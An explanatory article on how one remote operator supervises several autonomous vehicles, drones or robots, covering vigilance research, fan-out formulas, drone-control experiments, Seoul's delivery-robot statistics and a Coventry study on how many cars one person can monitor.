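# One remote operator for several autonomous vehicles or machines: how it works and where human oversight fails

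## What it means to supervise several machines from a distance

In remote supervision, a person in a control room, an office or a farmhouse looks after vehicles that drive themselves somewhere else. Farmers use it for tractors, mining companies for haul trucks, and transport companies for driverless lorries and taxis. Drone crews work in much the same way. The commercial appeal is that a conventional truck needs a driver for every hour it moves, whereas one remote operator may be able to look after several trucks that seldom need help.

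A remote operator supervises several vehicles from a distance, while an automated driving system on board each one (the hardware and software that drives it without a person) steers and brakes. The system usually works only under conditions its makers have specified, such as a mapped district, a fenced mine or dry weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 4, the vehicle drives itself inside its domain and needs nobody on board to take over. Some of these vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) expect remote operators to have a role even at the highest levels, because no passenger can step in when the software meets a road block it cannot handle.

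The job is older than driverless vehicles. Decades ago, people in factories, power stations and aircraft stopped controlling processes by hand and began supervising equipment that controlled them. Much of what researchers know about the remote operator's limits comes from those settings.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote monitoring means watching one or more machines continuously, with a duty to notice trouble unprompted. Suppose a tractor is harrowing a field with nobody in the cab while its owner watches the camera picture indoors. If straw clogs the harrow and the tractor has no sensor for that, the owner has to spot it. British rules for trials of self-driving vehicles require a trained and licensed safety driver. Parr and colleagues note that this person may now sit outside the vehicle, provided they can still exercise suitable control over it.

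In remote assistance, the operator provides information a machine requests or suggests a path, while the machine keeps doing the driving. The same tractor might stop in front of a dark shape in the stubble and send the owner a picture. The owner sees that it is an empty feed sack and clears the tractor to continue. Zoox, a robotaxi company, offers a version called TeleGuidance, in which a person guides the vehicle without taking control of it. Under SAE's definition, remote assistance occurs when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage and a person supplies information or advice so that the trip can continue. Choosing destinations and dispatching vehicles do not count, even if the remote assistant also does them.

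Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a machine from a distance in real time. The owner would be driving remotely if they used a joystick to back the tractor out of a soft patch. In 2019 Valeo, a French car parts supplier, demonstrated Drive4U Remote, a system for taking over a road vehicle from a distance when bad weather or a health problem on board interrupts a trip.

Remote driving depends far more on the data connection than assistance does. Pictures take time to reach the operator and commands take time to travel back, a delay called latency. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers about 14 metres each second, so it travels 7 metres during a round-trip delay of half a second, and further while the operator reacts. An operator who only approves a path can tolerate this delay because the vehicle does the braking, but cannot intervene directly when something has to happen at once.

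The terminology is not settled. Some researchers, and a United Nations working paper, use "remote assistance" for helping passengers and talking to tow-truck companies, and "remote management" for giving advice to the vehicle. Readers therefore can't learn much from a company's statement that its staff "only assist" unless they know what the staff's controls let them do. The same staff may also do more than one kind of work. Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, describe operators who mostly monitor, sometimes assist and rarely drive, and they treat switching between these modes as a recurring difficulty.

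### Watching, and waiting for a request

The limits of this arrangement depend most on who has to notice a problem. An operator who monitors the machines must find problems alone. With twenty camera feeds on the wall, the operator can look properly at only one at a time, and can hardly watch the other nineteen while helping that machine. An hour without any reported problems isn't reassuring either, since one may have gone unnoticed.

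An operator who answers requests can rest between them, because the machine has to detect when it needs help. But if its software misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no request. In ordinary operation, the strain on this arrangement comes from staffing. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 machines, 60 are running and 3 operators are on duty. If each running machine needs help once every two hours and each case takes three minutes, the operators receive 30 requests an hour, which take 90 minutes of their combined time. They have 180 minutes available, so on average they are busy half the time.

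If a cloudburst makes 20 machines stop in the same minute, three get help at once, the next three wait three minutes, and the last two wait 18 minutes. Average demand over the day barely changes, so an employer who staffs for the average will have too few people during the cloudburst. Staffing for the cloudburst means paying people to sit idle at other times, which removes much of the saving.

In practice the two arrangements overlap. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, model a control room whose operators help vehicles both on request and pre-emptively. The researchers also point out that operators are meant to handle situations that are not safety-critical, but in real traffic there may be no clear line between these and dangerous ones, or too little time to tell them apart.

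### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's clock test, an observer watched a 6-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one step a second. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key within eight seconds. The pointer made roughly 1,800 movements each half hour. *Vigilance Overload Measured by Computerized Mackworth Clock Test* (Ustun, Ozer and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 of these were double jumps, spaced between 45 seconds and 5 minutes apart, with none in the last ten minutes.

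Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* recounts an experiment in which people watched for signals for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but the break restored it completely. A telephone message after an hour, urging the observer to try harder, sharply improved performance, although waiting for the call had lowered it overall. Telling observers that a particular period was dangerous and would bring more signals had no effect.

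This decline in detecting rare signals is called the vigilance decrement, and it is smaller than its reputation suggests. Accuracy in the clock test fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports a wider range from later experiments in three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent in one, and from around 70 percent to a little over 50 percent in the other two. Observers in these experiments were already missing between one signal in seven and one in three at the start.

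Researchers agree that vigilance declines over time but still dispute the cause. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one they are unsure of, or stop paying attention for periods of time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that several recent analyses find stronger support for growing caution and lapses of attention than for any loss of perception. If that is right, breaks would help more than sharper cameras.

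People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so as an automated system improves and its faults become less frequent, a person watching it becomes less likely to catch each one. The effect of adding displays is less clear. In one experiment, detection declined from the first signal onward when people watched three displays at once. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, it declined little or not at all over several hours, though observers missed many signals throughout.

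How far these findings apply to vehicles is uncertain. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) compared 69 vigilance tasks from driving research with 18 features of the classic laboratory task. The tasks that were part of normal driving shared on average only 36 percent of those features. A person sitting still and watching a screen for rare events is arguably closer to Mackworth's observer than a driver is, but the clock test cannot be used to set a safe shift length for a tractor control room.

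### Situation awareness, and how automation erodes it

Noticing a signal is only the first part of the operator's task. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, published the standard account of the rest in 1995. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the things around one, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do next. An operator might see a cyclist on a robotaxi's camera (the first level), realize that the cyclist is about to pass a parked van whose door is opening (the second), and expect the cyclist to swerve into the taxi's path (the third). Attention and working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind while using it, limit how much of this anyone can do.

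A remote operator cannot feel the vehicle brake or the wheels slip, and relies entirely on cameras, microphones and position data, which arrive late and are sometimes incomplete. An operator with many machines must also work out the situation from scratch each time, because the previous case involved a different vehicle on a different street.

Automation adds a difficulty that would exist even in the driver's seat. A person who steers a vehicle stays aware of events through steering it. When the automated system does the work, the person loses that awareness and has to regain it during the takeover, the step from the first alert to the first effective action. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examined how automating a process may enlarge the difficulties with its human operator when designers leave that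 operator in charge of abnormal conditions. Those conditions are the hardest part of the job. To handle them, the operator needs to understand the process, which comes from practice that the automation has taken away, and to know its current state, which takes time to learn. A later commentary on the paper, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), concludes that such a plant needs a more skilled operator than before.

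### Over-reliance

Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's finding, but stated it more strongly than the data support. In a passage that Cabrall and colleagues quote, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain "effective visual attention" to a display where hardly anything changes. Laboratory participants continued to detect at least half the signals, though that rate gives little reassurance to a designer who relies on a human to catch a rare and dangerous fault.

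Operators also miss things because they trust the automation. An operator who has seen a system work correctly a thousand times checks it less carefully the next time. Human-factors researchers call this over-reliance or complacency. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested it in 1996 with a flight simulation in which an automated system handled the engine readings and failed once. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online summary of the literature, reports their results second-hand. People who monitored the system while also steering and managing fuel missed the failure more often than people doing the engine task by hand missed the same malfunctions. Those who were also steering and managing fuel were more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine readings did equally well early and late.

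In that last result, much of the problem came from competing tasks rather than from automation alone, at least over half an hour, and an operator with several machines has competing tasks. More than half of the leading airline captains in one survey thought "complacency" was the main cause of aviation accidents. However, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that some researchers consider the notion controversial. This is understandable, because the word sounds like a fault of character, whereas an operator with twenty machines has little choice but to trust the nineteen that seem to be working.

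### When the machine stops

Because people need time to understand a situation, designers give the machine a safe state to enter in the meantime. SAE calls it the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state to which a user or the automated system brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. Parr and colleagues describe it as a bridge between the failure of automated control and the moment a remote operator is ready to act. They doubt that an operator could do anything useful in the first instants after a collision.

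Remote supervision works well in an empty field. A tractor that stops between two rows of beans blocks nobody, and if its operator is at lunch, the farm loses only an hour's work. The operator can study the camera images, phone a neighbour or drive out to look.

Stopping in a traffic lane is different because the danger comes from other road users. Cars approaching at 100 km/h cover more than 800 metres in the half minute an operator might need to understand what has happened. A vehicle stopped on a bend may surprise their drivers, and one stopped in a narrow street can delay an ambulance. Impatient passengers may climb out into the traffic. Under a note in SAE's definition, a moving condition may also count as minimal risk where a full stop would increase the risk to the occupants or to others. A lorry might, for example, continue slowly to the next lay-by. But the fault may have left it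 without the working sensors and software it needs to keep driving.

A three-minute wait for an operator can be a nuisance on a farm but a hazard on a motorway. Knowing how many machines one person can safely supervise on a farm therefore doesn't help much in working out how many they can supervise on a motorway.

### Counting machines per operator

The usual measure of these arrangements is machines per operator, the number of machines divided by the number of operators on duty. The same fleet can have several such ratios, depending on which machines are counted. The invented fleet from earlier, with 100 machines, 60 of them running and 3 operators on duty, has about 33 machines per operator if every machine is counted and 20 if only running machines are.

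| What goes into the count | Calculation | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, operators on duty | 100 ÷ 3 | 33 |
| Running machines, operators on duty | 60 ÷ 3 | 20 |
| Running machines, while one operator takes a break | 60 ÷ 2 | 30 |
| Machines an operator is helping at a given moment | one case at a time | 1 |

A company can truthfully quote 33 machines per operator on duty to show efficiency, or tell a regulator that each operator deals with one machine at a time. An accountant might instead count everyone on the payroll. Filling three operator seats around the clock takes at least nine people on eight-hour shifts, which works out to about 11 machines per employee.

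A ratio of 20 machines per operator means different things for different jobs. An operator who monitors must divide their attention among 20 machines all day, while one who answers requests has 20 machines that might call for help. Andersson and Söderman observe that the workload from requests depends on how often vehicles need help and how long the help takes. Researchers use those two quantities to estimate how many machines one person can keep working, a number they call fan-out. The workload can change while the ratio stays at 20. Better software that halves the number of requests also halves the three operators' work, while heavy rain that doubles the requests fills all 180 minutes they have between them each hour.

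## How many machines can one person handle? The drone-control experiments

Suppose a farmer spends one minute helping a driverless tractor and can then ignore it for ten. The farmer could use those ten minutes to help other tractors. The formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle, is based on this idea. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah developed it in the early 2000s for robots that search buildings and open ground. Drone researchers adopted the formula and found that it left out the time machines spend waiting for a person.

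### From neglect time to fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines a robot's neglect time as how long it can go without human attention before its effectiveness, such as its speed towards a goal, falls to the lowest level someone has chosen to accept. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to reach the next obstacle, so it is shorter in a denser wood but unchanged in a larger one with the same spacing between trees.

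Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot going again. The person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and enter the command. Olsen and Goodrich expect the first three steps to take more effort than entering the command.

A robot's working life is then a repeating cycle of neglect and interaction, and the share of each cycle that requires a person is:

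interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

With 10 minutes of neglect time and 1 minute of interaction time, the share is one eleventh, so eleven such robots would fill all of a person's time. Fan-out is that share turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A driver can hardly neglect an ordinary car at all. Its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out close to one.

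In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "+ 1" by counting the interactions that fit into one machine's neglect time. If the first machine can run unattended for ten minutes, the operator has time for ten one-minute interactions, each with a different machine, which makes eleven machines in total. For a mixed group, they check whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One operator could not handle a harvester that needs help every three minutes and five tractors that take a minute each, even if the tractors could wait much longer, because attending to the tractors would take five minutes.

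Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a slightly different version. They divided "activity time", which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If the robot keeps moving while the operator deals with it, activity time covers the whole cycle and the result is again eleven. If it stands still, activity time is only the ten minutes of neglect and the result is ten. The two results are consistent because the operator looks after eleven machines, of which ten are running at any moment while the eleventh gets help.

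### Racing the search robots

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots in a maze. They first paid students to take part, but some didn't try very hard, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people competed at identical workstations to find ten hidden targets. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could realistically use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number moving at once.

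The robots came in three types with identical controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle. The second type bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and the third could detect obstacles a short distance ahead and plan a path around them.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
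| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The same people with the same screen could therefore keep between one and nine robots busy, depending on the software and the maze. When the researchers lowered the screen's resolution so that players had to scroll, fan-out for the planning robots in the harder maze fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

A slow robot takes longer to run into something, so a person can neglect it for longer. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The faster robots still covered about 80 percent more ground in total, even though each person handled fewer of them. A company could therefore raise its number of machines per operator by slowing the machines down, but each operator's machines would get less work done.

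The researchers also had trouble measuring neglect time. At first they put a robot in a random place, gave it a goal and timed it until it stopped making progress. The times were consistently longer than in actual use. Videos of the sessions showed that players redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and gave them short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A manufacturer that times its machine on a test track, with no worried operator to step in early, is likely to overestimate neglect time in the same way. The simulated robots never crashed, so the players had less reason to worry than the operator of a real machine.

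### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic formula contains no delay between the moment a machine needs help and the moment it starts to get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) One is time in a queue. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help together, one has to wait. The other is time during which a drone needs help and the operator has not noticed, which could last from seconds to minutes. This can happen to an operator who is overloaded, and also to one who is bored. With both delays included, the formula becomes:

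fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

where waiting time = time in the queue + time unnoticed

In the earlier example, if a machine waits an average of 1 minute each time it needs attention, the number one operator can handle falls from eleven (10 ÷ 1 + 1) to six (10 ÷ 2 + 1).

Each machine now runs for ten minutes, waits for one and gets help for one, so its cycle lasts twelve minutes. Six machines need six minutes of help per cycle, so the operator is busy only half the time. The operator can use the other half to look for trouble and to cope when several machines need help at once.

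When an operator only answers requests, the main delay is the time machines spend waiting in the queue, provided they recognise their own problems. An operator who monitors the machines may also take time to notice a problem, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment this caused more delay than the queue.

Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, with routes and targets assigned before take-off. The operator watched their progress on a map, changed routes when threat areas appeared or moved, and gave the commands to arm and fire. If a drone was going to be late for a target, the operator could ask for a later deadline, but a request sent at the last moment had no chance of approval. A drone at a holding point circled until the operator ordered it onwards, so an operator who forgot about it lost time even though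 no alarm had sounded and nothing had broken down.

When the researchers included the waits they had measured, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. It fell by 36 percent even under the most automated arrangement, "management by exception", in which the software acts by itself unless the operator overrules it, because operators were slow to notice problems. The researchers had expected this arrangement to do much better, since it should shorten both queues and interactions.

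These percentages are reductions in a calculated limit. The participants always had four drones, so the experiment did not test directly how many more they could have handled. Cummings and Mitchell present the new formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as a way to calculate the exact number of vehicles a person could control.

### What the formula leaves out

The waiting time in the formula is hard to choose because it depends on the number of machines. If every machine had a neglect time of exactly ten minutes and an interaction time of exactly one minute, eleven machines could take turns and none would ever queue. In practice, requests for help bunch together. If the two times vary at random around those averages, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of just over two minutes with eleven machines, and about eight are running at any moment instead of ten. With six machines,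 the average wait is around 40 seconds. Operators who share a queue can even out some of this bunching, but not a surge in which much of a fleet stops at once.

Switching between machines also takes time. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what is happening to it, so the operator has to turn to it before its performance reaches the lowest acceptable level. If understanding the situation adds 30 seconds to each one-minute interaction, the basic formula gives 10 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 7.7, which means seven machines instead of eleven.

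The effort of regaining context is also likely to grow with the number of machines, because the operator has more of them to check and more situations to remember. Olsen and Wood saw a sign of this when they varied the robots' speed. As fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, their estimate of the effort each interaction took fell by more than a quarter, although the controls stayed the same. Olsen and Goodrich think the need to regain context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

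The formula also treats every need as equally urgent, although ten seconds on a level crossing can matter far more than three minutes in an empty field. An operator can deal with urgent cases first only if something shows which cases are urgent.

Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem to that of a security guard with many cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, a quick intruder may slip past between views. If it picks the camera with the most movement, it will keep showing the guard trees on a windy night. A system that ranks robots by lack of progress could have a similar fault, and keep showing the operator one robot that has a broken wheel and should be abandoned.

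Finally, the machines have to be independent. If a grain cart must keep pace with a harvester, a problem with either can stop both. Adding machines may not help if the job has no room for them. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of the maze, the robots got in each other's way and fan-out was low, even though the players had attention to spare. To avoid this, Olsen and Wood spread the robots around the edge of the maze, which made the search less realistic.

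Even if all the assumptions hold, a fan-out of eleven means the operator works without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the eleven-machine example, staying below that level limits the operator to seven machines. Computer simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several operators sharing a group of robots also suggested that people may do better below their maximum capacity.

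### Fifteen drones watched, three controlled

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the person had to do for each vehicle.

Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues described a drone operator's work as three nested loops of control. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the middle one takes it along a route, and the outermost covers decisions about what the mission needs and where to point the camera. Checking the aircraft's health is part of all three. A person who has to work in the innermost loop has little attention left for other aircraft, so one person can control several only if automation takes over flying and routine navigation. With that much automation, the limit in Cummings's work was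 four or five vehicles for control and up to 12 for looser supervision.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, separated these jobs in a series of studies in a simulated control room. The first study tested only health monitoring, which means checking that each drone was working normally. The participants were five male military reservists, each with four to seven years' experience operating drones.

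The researchers began with the method then in use. Each operator had five drones and could see the data for only one at a time. The operator compared 13 readings from that drone with a paper checklist, whose acceptable values changed with the stage of the flight, and checked its position on a map. Checking one drone took about five minutes, so a full round would take about 25. A fault that appeared just after a check could go unseen for more than 20 minutes.

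The researchers then redesigned the screen, adding orange and red fault warnings and, in a later version, a graph of how a reading had changed over time. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. Instead of reading every number for each drone, the operator now responded when one changed colour. In the formula's terms, this shortened both the interactions and the time a fault stayed unnoticed.

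Operators who also had to manage the missions and cameras could handle at most three drones. A camera operator has to follow what is happening on the ground, and a coloured warning light can't replace that attention.

Neither number is very firm. The same five people tried all the versions of the health screen, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They were also experts working in a simulator. Novices or tired experts might manage fewer drones.

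Porat and colleagues next compared one operator with a team that had the same number of vehicles. The team generally did better, but a single operator did better when tasks were similar or the areas under observation overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating. The researchers came to think it was more useful to ask how to divide the work among several people than how many drones each could control. They quote John Senders, who argued that the ratio of drones to operators is irrelevant if one treats the whole team as a flexible system.

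More automation does not always let one person handle more machines. Porat and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Ruff and others in which operators did best when the software proposed an action and waited for their consent. They did worse both when they controlled everything by hand and when the software acted unless they objected. In a 2010 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, when the software revised its plans too often, having to read each new plan overloaded the operators and the whole system performed worse.

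### A hundred drones in a computer model

Delivery companies would like ratios far above three or fifteen machines per operator. NASA slides list an initial goal of one operator for four small delivery drones and a long-term goal of four operators for 400. The slides also propose collecting neglect times and service times from real operations, because the experiments had been run almost entirely in simulators.

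*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), or project A26, examined this larger scale for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Researchers from three universities carried out the project for ASSURE, a research alliance that works for the agency. The FAA wanted to know what it would need to settle before relaxing a rule that barred one person from operating several drones at once.

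The researchers studied two hypothetical operations. In the first, one supervisor in a comfortable control room oversaw up to 100 identical delivery drones, each on its own errand. In the second, the supervisor oversaw up to 11 drones of different kinds that had to work together to light controlled fires along a ridge in difficult terrain. For the delivery operation, the team listed 38 unexpected events and ten possible distractions, then ran computer models of a human supervisor to see what might affect performance.

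The researchers modelled the supervision of 100 drones, but no person actually did it. They had planned a simulation with human participants, but dropped it in 2021 and expanded the modelling instead. They chose the figure of 100 at the start as part of the delivery scenario, so it isn't evidence that anyone could do the job. They present the models as a guide to which experiments with people should come next.

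Their review of earlier research may be more useful for judging the existing numbers. They read about 100 papers, most of them on simulations with human participants, and found no field studies of the kinds of missions that companies are planning. The studies used groups of two to 20 vehicles. Most simulations did not reproduce realistic aircraft control, and most participants had no pilot's certificate. Very few studies recorded safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft. Experimenters often asked participants how hard the work felt, but the answers give little indication of what would happen over a town.

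Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia worked with the Florida Institute of Technology to fly five drones at once between simulated take-off and landing sites, according to Aerospace America magazine. Each supervisor monitored only one drone. The researchers then used simulations to study one person monitoring several, and showed operators still pictures of a control screen with ten vehicles on it.

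The operators said ten vehicles would give them too much information. They also said they could not watch several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine work so they could concentrate on an emergency. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new screen design.

The evidence on ten vehicles consisted of opinions about still pictures, and experienced operators can misjudge what they would manage with practice. A consultant who attended the NASA researchers' presentation reasonably came away thinking that more than four aircraft would be problematic, but the researchers had not measured four as the point at which people began to fail. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that how many aircraft one person can handle depends on what the operator has to do, and may differ between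 small drones and air taxis.

### Seoul's delivery robots and the 99.2 percent

On 2 December 2026, Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean delivery app Baemin, announced that its pavement delivery robots in Seoul's Gangnam district had covered 99.2 percent of their travel distance without human intervention (The Korea Times, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, 2026). The figure comes from the company's announcement, not a study, and it measures distance, although the headline refers to journeys.

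The share of distance a robot drives alone can differ greatly from the share of journeys it completes without help. For example, a robot that needs help over 16 metres of every two-kilometre delivery drives 99.2 percent of the distance alone but completes no deliveries without human help.

The same confusion appeared in August, when the company launched a new model. The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026) reported that 99 percent of "services" were completed without help, while Asia Today's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입* reported 99 percent of total distance.

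The share of distance driven autonomously is a poor measure of the operator's workload, because 99.2 percent could mean many short interventions or a few long ones. The fleet drives a little over 7,000 kilometres a month, so the remaining 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometres. If each intervention lasts for 10 metres, perhaps to get round a badly parked scooter, there are 5,600 a month. The robots operate 14 hours a day, so an operator would get one every four or five minutes. If each lasts for 500 metres, there are only 112 a month, or about one every four hours.

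The percentage could miss some interventions. A robot may stop at a kerb, send a picture and wait two minutes for permission to continue. This takes two minutes of the operator's time, but the robot covers no distance. If the company counts only metres driven under human control, the robot could do this at every kerb and still score 100 percent.

Calculating fan-out requires knowing how long a robot runs before it needs help and how long each intervention takes. The announcement gives a more relevant figure, that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, but it doesn't give the initial level. They could have fallen from eight per delivery to one, or from 0.8 to 0.1. In August the company reported an average run of 25 minutes per delivery. At that average, one intervention per delivery would mean that a running robot needs a person about every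 25 minutes, and 0.1 would mean about every four hours.

Woowa Brothers also said that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. The whole fleet has only a little over 20 robots, and they don't all move at the same time. Spread over 14 hours a day, 7,000 kilometres a month is about 17 kilometres an hour for all the robots combined. If a robot averages 5 km/h, only three or four are moving at a typical moment, though there must be more at busy times. The number of moving robots per operator may therefore be much closer to the original two or three than to 20.

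Part of the increase came from a change in the operator's job. Segye Ilbo's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다*, another Korean report on the announcement, explains that an operator at first had to keep watching two or three robots, but the system now passes on only the situations that need remote action. This shift from remote monitoring to remote assistance should let each operator handle more robots, even if the robots are no better.

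The operator depends on the system to detect trouble. The machine's size and speed limit the consequences of a mistake, since the new model weighs less than 100 kilograms and has a top speed of 15 km/h. But when a robot drives down the wrong street without requesting help, the error raises the percentage of distance driven without help.

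## Watching several automated vehicles in the laboratory: the Coventry study

Most of the drone experiments asked people to control machines as well as watch them. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell, of Coventry University in England, blamed this combination of tasks for much of the disagreement in earlier research, where estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles per person. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), they tested watching alone. Participants looked for cars that might need help and passed each one to someone else.

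### Up to nine cars on one screen

Twenty-four people took part, all experienced drivers who had done little monitoring. Each sat in a mock control room in front of a 50-inch screen divided into equal windows, like a CCTV display. Each window played a video of the road ahead of one simulated car driving around a computer model of suburban Coventry. Each person did four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine cars.

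The cars stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average, usually for an ordinary reason such as a red light, a queue or a passenger getting out. The researchers also staged longer stops, which they called "call dilemmas", to tempt participants to step in. These averaged 51 seconds. In some, the car sent a message requesting help. In others, it stayed put after the light had turned green, got boxed in at a junction, or stopped with no reason given. Each car had a call dilemma about once every ten minutes.

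Besides the picture, each window showed participants a timer of how long the car had been stationary and a short text such as "Stopped In Congestion". The car's software added a line to this text if it calculated that the car needed help. The window also had a coloured border, which was green when the car was moving. It turned amber when the car had stood still for ten seconds, and the researchers told participants to read this as a stop that was probably temporary. Red meant that the car had stopped and the software could not determine whether it could continue.

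Participants only had to decide whether to assign a car to a hypothetical remote driver. The researchers measured participants' response speed, accuracy, perceived workload and situation awareness.

### Where the figure of five comes from

Participants' situation awareness was highest with five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micro-manage, mistaking ordinary stops for trouble and calling the remote driver unnecessarily.

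Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), begins by saying that one person can safely monitor "up to five". In the paper's abstract, five is the bottom of the best range, and a person can cope with temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant loss of performance. The press release, however, says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The two accounts may refer to different measures, or performance may have fallen but too unevenly for a statistical test on 24 people to confirm it. A company planning its busiest hour would reach opposite conclusions from the two documents.

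The claim about surges also goes a little beyond the experiment. The number of cars stayed the same throughout each trial, so nobody faced a jump from five to nine. The researchers observed people watching nine cars steadily for a quarter of an hour.

### How far the number carries

Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 180 metres. The delay made no difference in the experiment because every staged event was a stop, and participants never had to notice a moving car about to do something dangerous. A car that runs a red light or turns into a flooded street doesn't start a timer or change a border, so the operator has to notice the problem from the picture alone. Five cars may be a reasonable number to watch for stoppages but far too many to watch for bad driving.

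The trials also lasted only 15 minutes, while a control-room shift lasts for hours. Observers in Mackworth's wartime clock test got worse over the first half hour. On the other hand, the participants were new to the job, and people who did it every day might manage more cars or step in less often.

Recorded video makes every trial comparable, but the footage plays on whatever the viewer decides, so mistakes have no consequences. A needless call didn't annoy a colleague or delay a passenger, and a missed one didn't leave an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. This could have made participants quicker to call than a paid operator would be, or more careless about missing things, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

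The study probably differed most from real work in how often something happened. Each car produced one call dilemma every ten minutes, so participants were seldom idle for long. A mature system should need help far less often. The last column of this table shows the gaps between events if each car needed help once every two hours, as in the hypothetical fleet earlier.

| Cars watched | Call dilemmas per 15-minute trial | Average gap between them | Average gap at one per car every two hours |
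|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 min 20 s | 40 min |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2 min | 24 min |
| 7 | 10.5 | 1 min 26 s | 17 min |
| 9 | 13.5 | 1 min 7 s | 13 min |

Participants already had too little to do when a dilemma came up about every three minutes. With the rarer events, even someone watching nine cars would wait four times as long. One could argue that operators of reliable cars should therefore watch more of them to stay busy, or that they would stop paying attention and miss the few events that mattered. The Coventry results don't show which is right, because the researchers varied the number of cars but not how often each car got stuck.

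In a later review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues noted that some commercial plans have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. They see a widening gap between what is commercially desirable and what may be appropriate. That is a fair warning if the operator is supposed to watch all 30, but if the operator only answers requests, five is the wrong number to compare with 30, because the Coventry participants were doing a different job.

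### Taking away the amber border

The researchers had added the amber border to help people notice cars that were likely to need them. To test whether it did, they ended one car's events in each trial with a long stop during which the border didn't change colour. For each participant, half of these stops were call dilemmas and half were ordinary stops that they were supposed to ignore.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that people called the remote driver more often without the alert, both when the car was stuck and when it was not. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the dilemmas without it. The alert reduced needless interventions, as they had hoped, but it also prevented some of the interventions they wanted.

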